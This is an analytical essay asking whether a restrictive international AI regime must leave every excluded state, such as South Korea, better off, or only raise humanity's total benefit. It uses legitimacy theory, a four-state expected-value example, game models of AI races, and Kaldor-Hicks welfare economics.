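# Must a restrictive AI regime benefit every state, or only humanity as a whole?

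## What a restrictive AI regime is compared with

A restrictive AI regime is an international arrangement that limits which states may develop frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) or how capable anyone may make them. No such regime exists yet. Researchers have drafted several, usually arguing that the world would be safer under them than in an uncontrolled race.

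Suppose the United States and China agree on a restrictive AI regime and tell South Korea to give up frontier AI. South Korea has something to lose, since its government supports a Sovereign AI Foundation Model project in which domestic consortia compete. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites ministry figures of eight notable South Korean models in 2025, against 59 for the United States and 35 for China. The best Korean models still trail the leaders. Washington and Beijing explain that a global catastrophe will become less likely if South Korea stops. Korean ministers could accept this and still want to know whether their country would be better off. If it would not, does that make the regime unjustified, or is a gain to humanity as a whole enough?

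### Frontier AI and the regimes that would limit it

In practice, a frontier model differs from other models in the scale of its training, the process in which it learns from data. Training takes compute, or processing power, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, while a cluster of only a few chips can then run it. Most designs for a restrictive regime target training because inspectors can find such a large, expensive installation. Once a dangerous model exists, people can copy it, and containing it would mean monitoring small clusters as well.

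A detailed draft comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work, as Barnett does, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and they want a halt. Their restrictions fall on chips, training runs and research:

- Any cluster larger than 16 H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia), or the equivalent in other chips, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Member states would also track the production of new chips.
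- Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would begin at about a quarter of that scale.
- Research that advances AI toward superintelligence would stop, because better algorithms let a small training run achieve what once took a large one. So would research that makes cheating harder to detect.

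People could go on using the AI systems that already exist.

Scher and colleagues fear human extinction most. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and argue that nobody knows how to give such a system goals compatible with human survival. They also list wars, engineered biological weapons, mass surveillance and economic upheaval as dangers, but think humanity could probably survive those. Experts disagree about the odds. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

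The same fear explains why a regime would extend to South Korea. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the pause would last until the next developer caught up, likely in a couple of years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise expects signatories to pressure everyone else, since the danger is to all of humanity. A government may therefore be bound in practice by rules it never accepted. "Excluded state" here means any state that the regime keeps from developing frontier AI, whether or not it has signed.

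As of late 2026, few states have a frontier AI program to lose. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that a single Taiwanese company makes almost every leading AI chip. Most excluded states would be giving up the ambition to build a frontier program, or the option to pursue one later.

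### Buchanan and Keohane's three criteria

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would mean forgoing useful AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead. The United States is the only country whose loss they list. They still favor a halt because they believe that racing toward superintelligence carries greater risks.

Political theorists have also examined this way of defending an institution, by comparing what it achieves with the alternatives, outside AI. In a prominent paper, *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane (2006) ask when bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) or the UN Security Council have the right to rule, meaning to make rules and penalize breaking them. This is a moral question, separate from whether people believe the institution has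 that right. They argue that a legitimate institution need not be fully just, because people disagree too much about justice to coordinate on it, and progress toward it needs working institutions in the meantime. They do not require every state to consent, though they presume that a legitimate institution has the ongoing consent of democratic states. They propose three substantive criteria.

An institution has minimal moral acceptability if it does not persist in serious injustice. For Buchanan and Keohane, serious injustice means above all violating the least controversial human rights, those to physical security, liberty and subsistence. A ban on large training runs does not obviously infringe any of these rights, although harsh enforcement might.

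An institution lacks integrity when there is a pattern of egregious disparity between what it does and the procedures or goals it professes. The main example is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program of the 1990s, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and in which more than half of the participating companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. The WTO is an example closer to AI. If it claims to bring the benefits of free trade to all its members but consistently adopts policies that shut out the weaker ones, its claim to legitimacy suffers. So the distribution of benefits can matter under this criterion, but only if the institution has made a promise about it. If the founders of an AI regime promised prosperity to every member and excluded states saw none of it, the regime would lack integrity. It would not lack integrity on this ground if the founders had promised only a lower risk of extinction.

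Comparative benefit is the criterion that bears most directly on South Korea's question. Buchanan and Keohane think that global institutions are justified mainly, perhaps only, as instruments. States have reason to treat the rules as binding because the institutions "provide benefits that cannot otherwise be obtained." An institution's legitimacy comes into question if there is "an institutional alternative, providing significantly greater benefits," and if that alternative is feasible, reachable without excessive transition costs, and minimally acceptable morally. The existence of a slightly better alternative, or of a much better but infeasible one, is therefore not an objection.

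### Whose benefit counts

Buchanan and Keohane do not specify in this definition whose benefits they are comparing. In *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, Karlsson Schaffer (2010) objects by asking, "Comparative benefit for whom?" The paper's example is an institution for preventing irregular migration, which might serve governments in rich destination countries and in poor countries of origin while harming would-be migrants and much of the wider population in both places. A different migration regime might reverse the gains and losses. Adding up harms and benefits gives no guidance unless someone specifies whose benefits count and how to weigh them when they conflict.

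Karlsson Schaffer also argues that Buchanan and Keohane mistake political disagreement for a lack of knowledge. That seems right for AI. Even if every government accepted the same estimates of extinction risk with and without the regime, South Korea and the United States could still disagree about whether a loss to South Korea counts against the regime.

Two remarks elsewhere in Buchanan and Keohane's essay suggest an answer but don't settle the question. Buchanan and Keohane write that institutions ought to meet standards "more demanding than mere mutual benefit," measured against some relevant situation without the institution. On a natural reading, an institution must at least benefit everyone, so a regime that left South Korea worse off would not meet these standards. But they also hold that a legitimate institution has the right to rule even when it does not act in the rational self-interest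 of everyone under its rules. The two remarks are compatible, because a state can gain from a regime and still have a selfish reason to cheat or to hold out for better terms. However, both come from a discussion of what judgments of legitimacy are for, and Buchanan and Keohane include neither in the criterion itself.

Critics of global institutions often complain that rich countries dominate them and that, even where everybody benefits, the richer members gain unjustifiably more. Buchanan and Keohane admit that a ban on violating basic human rights does not address this complaint, and they do not treat meeting all three of their criteria as enough to make an institution legitimate. They propose a procedural remedy, in which an institution releases reliable information about how it works and lets outsiders contest its goals. For an AI regime, that might mean publishing estimates of what each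 state gains and loses. These would help an excluded state make its case, but they would not settle how much weight the case deserves. An excluded state may also have a stronger grievance than the one Buchanan and Keohane discuss, because the familiar complaint is about unequal gains and this state may gain nothing.

A regime that fails on comparative benefit could still be legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane call their criteria "counting principles," a phrase they take from the philosopher John Rawls. The more of them an institution satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. So even if harm to South Korea counts, it only weakens the regime's claim, and other merits may outweigh it.

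### The race as the comparison

In Buchanan and Keohane's definition, the alternative is another institution, so their criterion, read strictly, compares a proposed AI regime with other possible regimes, not with a race. The situation without any institution matters to them in two other ways. First, their basic justification for institutions is that these provide what people could not get otherwise. Second, they allow that an institution might fail one or two of the criteria and still be legitimate if no feasible alternative arrangement exists, if life without the institution would be "sufficiently grim," and if there is reason to believe that the institution has the resources and the political will to correct the fault.

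Anyone who expects an AI race to end in extinction will think it bad enough to support leniency toward a flawed regime. The last condition for leniency is harder to meet. If the regime's fault is that excluded states lose, its members must have both the means and the intention to address those losses, and they can fear the race without having either.

A restrictive AI regime should first be compared with a race, meaning frontier AI development by competing states with no agreement to limit it, because defenders of restriction invoke this comparison and most of them expect a race if negotiations fail. Finke describes the present situation in similar terms, with several developers who want, or say they want, to slow down and spend more on safety but would be overtaken if they did. Comparing the regime with a better-designed one, or with a fair division of AI's benefits, can lead to a different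 verdict.

Even without a restrictive regime, states can be denied access to the most advanced AI models. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models, and later lifted the order. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) treats the episode as a reminder that much of the world depends on Washington's whims for frontier AI. Without a regime, then, South Korea would be a trailing competitor with weaker models of its own and uncertain access to better ones. Any loss it suffers under a regime has to be measured from that position, because assuming it would otherwise be at the frontier would exaggerate the loss.

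There are two ways to test a restrictive AI regime against the race as a baseline. A regime passes the aggregate test if its total expected benefit exceeds that of the race, however that benefit is distributed. It passes the party-by-party test only if each affected party expects to do at least as well under the regime as in the race. Both tests calculate expected benefit by weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability.

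The choice between the aggregate test and the party-by-party test affects how a regime should be designed. Suppose two versions of a regime differ only in that members of one compensate excluded states. If a dollar is worth about the same to whoever receives it, the payments redistribute benefit without adding to the total, so the aggregate test gives no reason to prefer the version with compensation. But the payments could allow a regime that would otherwise fail the party-by-party test to pass it. Whether the version with compensation offers "significantly greater benefits," in Buchanan and Keohane's phrase, therefore depends on which test applies, which they leave open.

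Advocates of restriction tend to conflate benefit to every state with benefit to humanity. Finke concludes that an agreement would address the largest single risk facing each potential signatory, and humanity as a whole. That may well be true of South Korea. But a country that reduces its largest risk may not end up better off, because it also forgoes whatever it would have gained from the AI race.

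## How an excluded state can lose while the risk of catastrophe falls

A restrictive AI regime changes both the chance of a global catastrophe and what an excluded state has if no catastrophe happens. A short calculation combining the two gives the largest sacrifice that a given fall in risk can justify to that state.

### The tolerable loss

Let p be the chance of a global catastrophe. Let B be the value of what a state has if none occurs, including its income, security, health and freedom to make its own decisions. B is an average, because a future without a catastrophe can still go well or badly for a particular state. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the state's expected value is:

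(1 − p) × B

A race and a regime produce different values of p and B. The state does worse under the regime if:

(1 − p_regime) × B_regime < (1 − p_race) × B_race

Dividing both sides by (1 − p_regime) × B_race leaves B_regime / B_race on the left, which is the share of B that the state keeps. Subtracting each side from one then gives the share it gives up. The state loses from the regime when that share is larger than:

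(p_race − p_regime) / (1 − p_regime)

A state's tolerable loss is the share of B it can lose under the regime and still break even. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent in the race and 5 percent under the regime. The tolerable loss is then 0.15 / 0.95, or 15.8 percent. The regime raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80 to 95 percent, so a state that keeps 84.2 percent of B breaks even, because 95 percent of 84.2 is 80.

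The tolerable loss is largest if the regime removes the risk entirely, and it then equals the race risk. With a race risk of 20 percent, taking more than a fifth of B from a state could not be justified unless the state were compensated.

### Four states

Four invented states show how the total can rise while one state loses. Their B values are in the same arbitrary units, so they can be added.

The leader keeps developing frontier AI under the regime, with fewer rivals and less pressure to spend. The ally has no frontier program and relies on the leader's systems with or without the regime. The poor state never had a program either, but AI services become slightly more expensive for it under the regime. The capable excluded state resembles South Korea. It has companies that could compete in a race, though they probably wouldn't win, and it has to give them up under the regime.

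| State | B in the race | B under the regime | Expected value in the race | Expected value under the regime | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 110 | 80 | 104.5 | +24.5 |
| Ally | 50 | 50 | 40 | 47.5 | +7.5 |
| Poor state | 20 | 19 | 16 | 18.05 | +2.05 |
| Capable excluded state | 60 | 42 | 48 | 39.9 | −8.1 |
| Total | 230 | 221 | 184 | 209.95 | +25.95 |

The regime passes the aggregate test but fails the party-by-party test. The poor state gains because it gives up only 5 percent of B, well below the tolerable 15.8 percent. The capable excluded state gives up 30 percent and loses overall. The lower risk alone would have raised its expected value by 9, from 48 to 57, but the fall in B from 60 to 42 takes away 17.1.

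If no catastrophe happens, the four states together have less under the regime than in the race, 221 against 230. The overall gain from the regime comes entirely from the lower risk of catastrophe. That gain is about three times the excluded state's loss, so the other states could afford to pay it a break-even transfer, the smallest payment that would leave it as well off as in the race.

These results depend heavily on how dangerous the race is. If the capable excluded state puts the race risk at 8 percent and still expects 5 percent under the regime, its tolerable loss drops to 3.2 percent and its expected loss nearly doubles, to 15.3. A poor state that shares this estimate also loses, going from 18.4 in the race to 18.05 under the regime. At 8 percent, even the total falls slightly, from 211.6 to 209.95.

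With the B values in the table and a regime risk of 5 percent, the regime raises the total if the race risk exceeds 8.7 percent, but the capable excluded state gains only if the race risk exceeds 33.5 percent. Between those two figures, the regime passes the aggregate test and fails the party-by-party test. Many serious estimates of AI risk fall in that range, so a South Korean minister could think that AI is very dangerous and still conclude that the regime would leave South Korea worse off.

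The excluded state could also end up with much less than a B of 60 in a race, because one competitor might win outright and dictate terms to everyone else. If this happens in half of the races that avoid catastrophe, and leaves the excluded state with a B of only 20, its B in the race averages 40 and its expected value is 32. It then gains from the regime, which still gives it 39.9. A chance of domination just above one in four would be enough to reverse the original result.

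Some states might rate domination even lower. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that states put survival first and regard being at an adversary's total mercy as a worst case, as bad as human extinction. An excluded state that thought this way would value domination at zero, and a 17 percent chance of it would be enough to make the state worse off under the regime.

This argument for the regime only works if the regime makes domination less likely. Suppose the leader keeps developing AI and remains just as likely to dominate, and domination again leaves the excluded state with 20. The excluded state's expected value under the regime is then 29.45, below the 32 it expects in the race. A state that fears domination therefore has reason to support a halt that binds the leaders, but to oppose a regime that only stops everybody else.

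### What exclusion takes away

The most obvious loss for an excluded state is an AI industry, with its profits, skilled jobs, tax revenue and the expertise that other companies draw on. A country can lose these without any regime. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, which many people then took as a vote of confidence in British AI. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, counts Britain's failure to keep the company as a major strategic loss.

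But an excluded state also stops paying for development, so the fall in B should include only the gains it loses minus the money it saves. If its companies would have spent billions and failed to catch up, exclusion could even save it money overall.

The harm from depending on foreign suppliers is harder to estimate. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes a dilemma for mid-sized economies. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier countries can exploit them by stealing data, restricting service, imposing unfavorable terms of trade or withholding the best capabilities. If they limit adoption to avoid this, they risk falling behind in productivity, science and military strength.

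Mid-sized economies face this dilemma in a race too, as the American order cutting off foreign access to Anthropic's models showed. But in a race, a country that dislikes its supplier's terms can threaten to build its own model, alone or with others. A regime that bans frontier development can make the dilemma worse by removing that threat, even if the threat may be weak.

AI prices depend on competition among suppliers. An essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two reasons why AI companies might capture only a small part of the value that AI creates. Producers of general-purpose technologies often fail to capture most of that value, and competition between frontier companies selling similar products might push prices down. A regime that licensed only one or two developers would weaken this competition, but a halt that left today's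 companies selling their current models might not.

A race also produces open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to Chatham House, these let a country adapt near-frontier AI to its own languages and needs without relying on a single provider. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that would ban training runs as large as the one behind DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. Existing models would remain available, but developers would stop releasing better ones. This matters to poor states as well as capable ones, since a free model may be the best that a poor state can afford. It is one reason the poor state's B falls in the example even though that state had no program to give up.

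A regime could raise or lower B by changing an excluded state's relative military strength. If the leaders continue developing AI under the regime, their military lead over the excluded state may grow, and that state has given up one way of closing the gap. If the leaders stop too, the gap may stay narrower than it would have in a race. Two regimes with the same effect on the risk of catastrophe could therefore produce very different values of B for an excluded state.

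### Middle powers in a race

How much an excluded state loses also depends on how it would have fared in the race. Most writing on this concerns middle powers such as South Korea, Japan, Britain and France, which have wealth and technical skill but trail the United States and China in frontier AI.

The Forethought essay is the bleakest, predicting that American companies will probably develop superintelligence on American soil and that the United States could eventually produce 99 percent of the world's output. By default, middle powers would be left far behind. The essay advises them to bargain for access to frontier AI while they still have something to offer. They could host data centers, invest in American AI companies and give the United States diplomatic support, while keeping open the option of selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. If the United States still seems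 on course for total dominance, the essay recommends that they demand a pause.

The author does not recommend that middle powers develop frontier AI themselves, because catching up looks too hard. If that is right, they lose little under a regime that forbids it. Given this and the prediction of American dominance, a halt that also binds the United States looks attractive to a country like South Korea.

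The essay also contains a more hopeful argument. AI creates economic value when combined with things such as factories, physical labor, expert knowledge, relationships with suppliers and trusted brands. Most of these are outside the United States. If their owners keep much of the gain, countries that merely have access to frontier AI could stay economically relevant indefinitely.

Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, take a similar view. They think that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Chatham House describes several ways of going about this:

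- The United Arab Emirates has aligned itself with the United States, giving up hopes of full technological independence for privileged access to American AI and large investments in infrastructure. A partner in this position has little room to maneuver if American priorities change.
- Japan hedges. It uses American chips, cloud services and frontier models while paying for Japanese-language models for government services. Hedging preserves the ability to switch suppliers, but it takes technical expertise and may arouse suspicion on all sides.
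- EU members pool computing and research. Chatham House doesn't expect the EU to become a frontier leader, but thinks it can gain some autonomy and bargaining power.

All of this is forecasting and strategic advice. Nobody has observed how a middle power fares alongside a country with superintelligence, and the present success of a few adopters is weak evidence of how one would fare.

If middle powers prosper mainly by using AI, they might lose little from a ban on building it, even though the optimistic view raises B in the race and so seems to count against a regime. Suppose that developing frontier AI accounts for only 8 of the capable excluded state's B of 60, and that the regime leaves its access to other countries' AI untouched. Its B falls to 52, a loss of 13.3 percent, but its expected value rises from 48 to 49.4. The regime leaves the state worse off overall when it also worsens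 that access by raising prices, limiting supply or freezing the technology that the state would have adopted. A worldwide halt freezes the technology by design, so a country that adopts AI successfully may lose more from a halt than from a regime that lets a few developers continue and obliges them to sell to everyone, although such a regime might reduce the risk of catastrophe less.

### Game models of races and moratoria

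Researchers have also built formal models of AI races, but most of the recent ones address a different problem: whether two front-runners that agreed to restrain themselves would have an incentive to comply.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American policy research organization RAND, models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for humans on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. That country receives a large payoff, and the other receives a smaller one from adopting what its rival has built. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by the same amount, c, which represents the added danger.

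Let x be the chance that a country at the baseline pace still finishes first against an accelerating rival. Accelerating then pays, whatever the rival does, if:

(0.5 − x) × (first payoff − second payoff) > c

For example, with payoffs of 100 and 40 and x at 0.3, the left side is 12. If c is below 12, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates even though both would be better off if neither did. If c is above 12, they are in a coordination game, in which each prefers the baseline pace if the other keeps to it. Both may still accelerate, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same. In a version with many rounds, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and the baseline pace brings higher payoffs in the meantime.

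Katzke and Futerman believe the United States and China are in the second situation, which they call a trust dilemma. In their view, a race to superintelligence risks war, loss of control over AI and the end of liberal democracy in the winning country, so both governments should prefer mutual restraint. Their account also explains why a government might race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build superintelligence.

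*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. Racing against a rival that has paused is worthwhile only if the chance of doom is below W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is how bad doom would be. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. When the chance of doom is very low and the gain from winning exceeds the loss from losing, both sides prefer a race to a mutual pause, which the paper calls a deadlock. If one side is more likely to win, it can be the only one that prefers a race. Such a state has something to lose from restraint, but it is a likely winner of the race rather than an excluded state.

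A more detailed model comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Each of two states, a front-runner and a laggard, either races toward superintelligence or pauses to maximize safety. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure that the researchers base on surveys of AI experts. If a state that paused wins, there is none. The model also includes the gap in capability between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage, and uncertainty about whether anyone can develop superintelligence. Depending on these, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds":

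- In Safe Harmony, catastrophe would be so costly that each state pauses whatever the other does.
- In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it does not.
- In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.
- In Preemption, both race.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas put two evenly matched states in Preemption when the prize is winner-takes-all and uncertainty is low, unless the loss from a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the outcome depends on trust, and above 8.9 both states pause. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest and that growing concern about AI is making this more likely, though they think competition still dominates today.

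Their model lets the harm from a catastrophe exceed the value of victory, while the four-state example gives catastrophe a value of zero. This difference can change whether the capable excluded state gains or loses under the regime. If that state values a catastrophe at −60 and a race without one at 60, its expected value is 36 in the race and 36.9 under the regime, so it gains slightly. A government that cares about future generations, or about people elsewhere, might well value extinction below zero.

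*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to the form (1 − p) × B. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that each assign a value of 1 to survival and split strategic control, worth 4, equally. Each therefore has 3 if it survives. Under a mutual pause, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and each country's costs are 0.2, so its expected value is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. In a race, the chance is 40 percent and the costs are 0.8, so the expected value falls to 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

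A country that secretly advanced while the other paused would get a payoff of 3.2, so the pause needs monitoring. Both countries will pay for that monitoring only while it costs less than they gain from cooperating. Stocks of computing power keep growing during the pause, which lets a cheater catch up faster and makes deterrence more expensive. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months.

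The risks in these models imply very different tolerable losses for an excluded state:

- If the race risk is 15 percent, as in Roussel and colleagues, and a pause removes it, a state can give up 15 percent of B. The capable excluded state, which gives up 30 percent, would lose.
- The 40 and 10 percent in Gan's game allow a loss of 33.3 percent, so the same state would gain slightly.
- Gan also simulates a scenario in which a race carries an 80 percent risk and a three-year mutual pause 2.3 percent. A state could then give up almost four-fifths of B and still come out ahead.

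Gan's figures are illustrative inputs and a simulated scenario, not estimates. Still, someone who finds the 80 percent figure plausible has little reason to worry that exclusion leaves states worse off, while the problem is serious for people who put the risk at 10 or 20 percent.

None of these models includes states other than the front-runners. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, also models only the United States and China. It finds that a growing risk of existential catastrophe could lead them to cooperate on nonproliferation, which means keeping the technology from other countries. The games leave out those countries' gains and losses. Roussel and colleagues justify using two players by pointing to how concentrated computing power and talent are. That is a good reason to consider only two states when asking who could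 build superintelligence, but a poor one when asking who would lose from a moratorium.

Both they and Abraham and colleagues suggest adding players in future work. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain. But an excluded state differs from an additional racer because it may have little chance of winning. It would still suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, and the regime may reduce the benefits it gets from AI that others develop. The second-place payoff in the RAND model captures part of this position, but in that model both countries have an equal chance of coming first when they choose the same pace.

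The models also leave out any fall in B from restraint. In the games of Abraham and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues, and Gan, each front-runner has the same prospects when both hold back as when both race, apart from the danger and the costs of development. Mutual restraint therefore makes both of them better off by assumption, and the only obstacle is the temptation to cheat. In Gan's game, the two countries' shares of strategic control add up to one whether they cooperate or race, so South Korea has no share in either case. An agreement that raises both players' payoffs from 1.0 to 2.5 could leave South Korea better or worse off without changing anything in the game.

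## Judging the regime by its total benefit

To apply the aggregate test, an analyst lists everyone the regime affects, estimates what each expects to gain or lose compared with the race, and adds up the results. In the four-state example the total is +25.95, so the regime passes. It would pass by the same margin if the capable excluded state, which loses 8.1, swapped results with the poor state, which gains 2.05.

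The four states' gains and losses can be added only because the example gives them in the same units. A real analyst has to choose a unit and decide whether to count people who don't exist yet, and these choices can change the verdict on the regime.

### Money, welfare and future generations

If gains and losses are measured in money, a state's gain is the most it would pay to have the regime, and its loss is the least it would accept to put up with it. Money is easy to add, but a million dollars matters more to Malawi than to the United States, so a welfare sum multiplies each gain or loss by a welfare weight, which is larger for poorer states. One common rule makes the weight inversely proportional to wealth, so a dollar counts double for someone half as rich. If the four states have equal populations and B in the race measures their wealth, the weights are 1 for the leader, 1.67 for the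 capable excluded state, 2 for the ally and 5 for the poor state.

An analyst can also include future generations. Suppose the catastrophe is extinction, and the lives of everyone born later are worth 1,000 units if humanity survives. The chance of survival is 80 percent in the race and 95 percent under the regime, so the expected value of those lives is 800 units in the race and 950 under the regime. Counting them adds 150 units to the regime's total gain.

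The table gives all three sums, first with the usual race risk of 20 percent and then with 10 percent. The risk under the regime stays at 5 percent.

| Race risk | Money | Welfare | Welfare including future generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | +25.95 | +36.25 | +186.25 |
| 10 percent | +2.95 | −3.75 | +46.25 |

At a race risk of 10 percent, the regime increases total money but reduces total welfare, because most of the gains go to the leader, whose gains have the lowest welfare weight. But welfare weights don't always help a country like the capable excluded state. At a race risk of 20 percent, they make the regime look better, because the ally and the poor state both gain and are poorer than the state that loses. South Korea would be in a similar position, since most of the world is poorer.

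Future generations have a much larger effect than the weights. With their 150 units in the money sum, the regime would pass even if it took everything from the ally, the poor state and the capable excluded state. The four states together could lose 84 percent of the 230 units they would have in a race that avoids catastrophe, and the regime would still pass. If the future is worth more than about 1,227 units, they could lose everything. Someone who expects humanity to last for thousands of generations would probably choose a far higher figure, and then no loss to present states, however distributed, could make this regime fail.

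This calculation assumes that the future is equally good with or without the regime. The tolerable loss of 15.8 percent also applies to future generations. If the regime made their lives worse by more than that, it would harm them on balance despite the lower risk of extinction. A regime that left a few governments in permanent control of AI might do that.

### The Kaldor–Hicks test

Adding up welfare requires comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, and many economists in the 1930s doubted that anyone could do this. Their standard example was Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had restricted grain imports. Repeal made bread cheaper but hurt landowners. According to the encyclopedia entry *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the community's gain exceeded the landowners' loss only if everyone affected counted as equal in some sense.

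Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that economists didn't need this assumption. They only had to show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating the landlords, he argued in a passage quoted in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law. He called whether anybody should actually pay the landlords "a political question."

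Hicks (1939) defended the same idea in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*. He compared adding up people's satisfactions to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Any total requires weights, and equal weights are only one possible choice. The Kaldor–Hicks test avoids this problem by comparing each party's position only with its own position before the change. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, even if they never do so.

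In the four-state example, the winners gain 34.05 and the loser loses 8.1. The winners could pay the loser 8.1 and keep 25.95, so the regime passes the Kaldor–Hicks test even if they pay nothing. When everything is valued in a single unit and payments cost nothing to make, this test always gives the same result as the money sum, but the justification is different. It assumes only that a Pareto improvement (a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off) is possible, not that a unit means as much to the leader as to the excluded state.

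Hicks was more concerned about the losers than the test requires. He wrote that economic progress had accumulated "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name." He saw no generally acceptable principle for deciding when to compensate them. But he advised economists to consider every reform together with some measure of compensation and judge the combined effects, including any production lost because of the compensation. Designers of an AI regime who followed this advice would draft payments to excluded states alongside the restrictions.

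### How the test can contradict itself

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass the Kaldor–Hicks test. This can happen only when there are at least two goods. Suppose that two countries, North and South, each prefer one shipload of chips and one of grain to two shiploads of either, and prefer two shiploads of a good to one.

| | North has | South has |
|---|---|---|
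| Before the change | 2 chips | 1 grain |
| After the change | 1 chips | 2 grain |

South gains from the change and North loses, but South could give North a shipload of grain. North would then have one shipload of chips and one of grain, which it prefers to its original two shiploads of chips. South would be back to one shipload of grain, no worse off than before. The change therefore passes.

Now suppose that South pays nothing and someone proposes going back. North would gain and South would lose. But North could give South a shipload of chips, leaving South with one shipload of each good, which it prefers to two of grain. North would still have one shipload of chips, as it had before the reversal, so going back passes too.

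Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal fails. The regime in the four-state example meets this stricter standard. If the states returned to the race, the capable excluded state would gain 8.1 and the others would lose 34.05, so it could not fully compensate them. But the example has only one unit of value, and as The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains, the contradiction cannot arise when there is only one good. A real regime would change the supply of many goods at once, perhaps reducing AI services and increasing whatever people produce instead.

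Economists disagree about how often reversals occur. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, argued that if an economy's production possibilities stay the same, reversals occur only with inferior goods, which people buy less of as they get richer. Their later erratum, *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods*, concerns this claim. They also argued that when production possibilities change, a reversal can occur only if each situation allows some combination of goods that the other does not. Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, consider this unlikely for ordinary technical progress but easy to cause through legal change. A ban on large training runs is a legal change, so an analyst should check for reversals before relying on the test.

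Ellerman (2014), in *On a fallacy in the Kaldor–Hicks efficiency–equity analysis*, raises a problem that arises even in ordinary cases. Mary values an apple at 50 cents, John values it at a dollar, and he buys it from her for 75 cents. Measured in money, moving the apple to John creates 50 cents of value, and moving the 75 cents to Mary creates none. Measured in apples, the 75 cents is worth three-quarters of an apple to John and one and a half apples to Mary, so the payment creates three-quarters of an apple of value and moving the apple creates none.

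Economists who use the Kaldor–Hicks test usually recommend the change that increases wealth and treat compensation as a separate question of fairness. Ellerman's example shows that the choice of unit determines which part of a deal seems to increase wealth. An analyst who measured an AI regime's effects in access to frontier models instead of dollars might find that paying the excluded state raised the total. So the fact that compensation adds nothing to a total in dollars is a weak reason to leave it out.

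### Why accept a loss to some states

Despite these problems, there is a good case for judging an AI regime by its total benefit. A global catastrophe would harm every state, including those with no AI program and no seat at the negotiations. Even the capable excluded state benefits from the lower risk, though it loses more from the fall in B. If its objection stopped the regime, the other three states would lose 34.05 to spare it a loss of 8.1, and future generations, who can't object, would lose much more.

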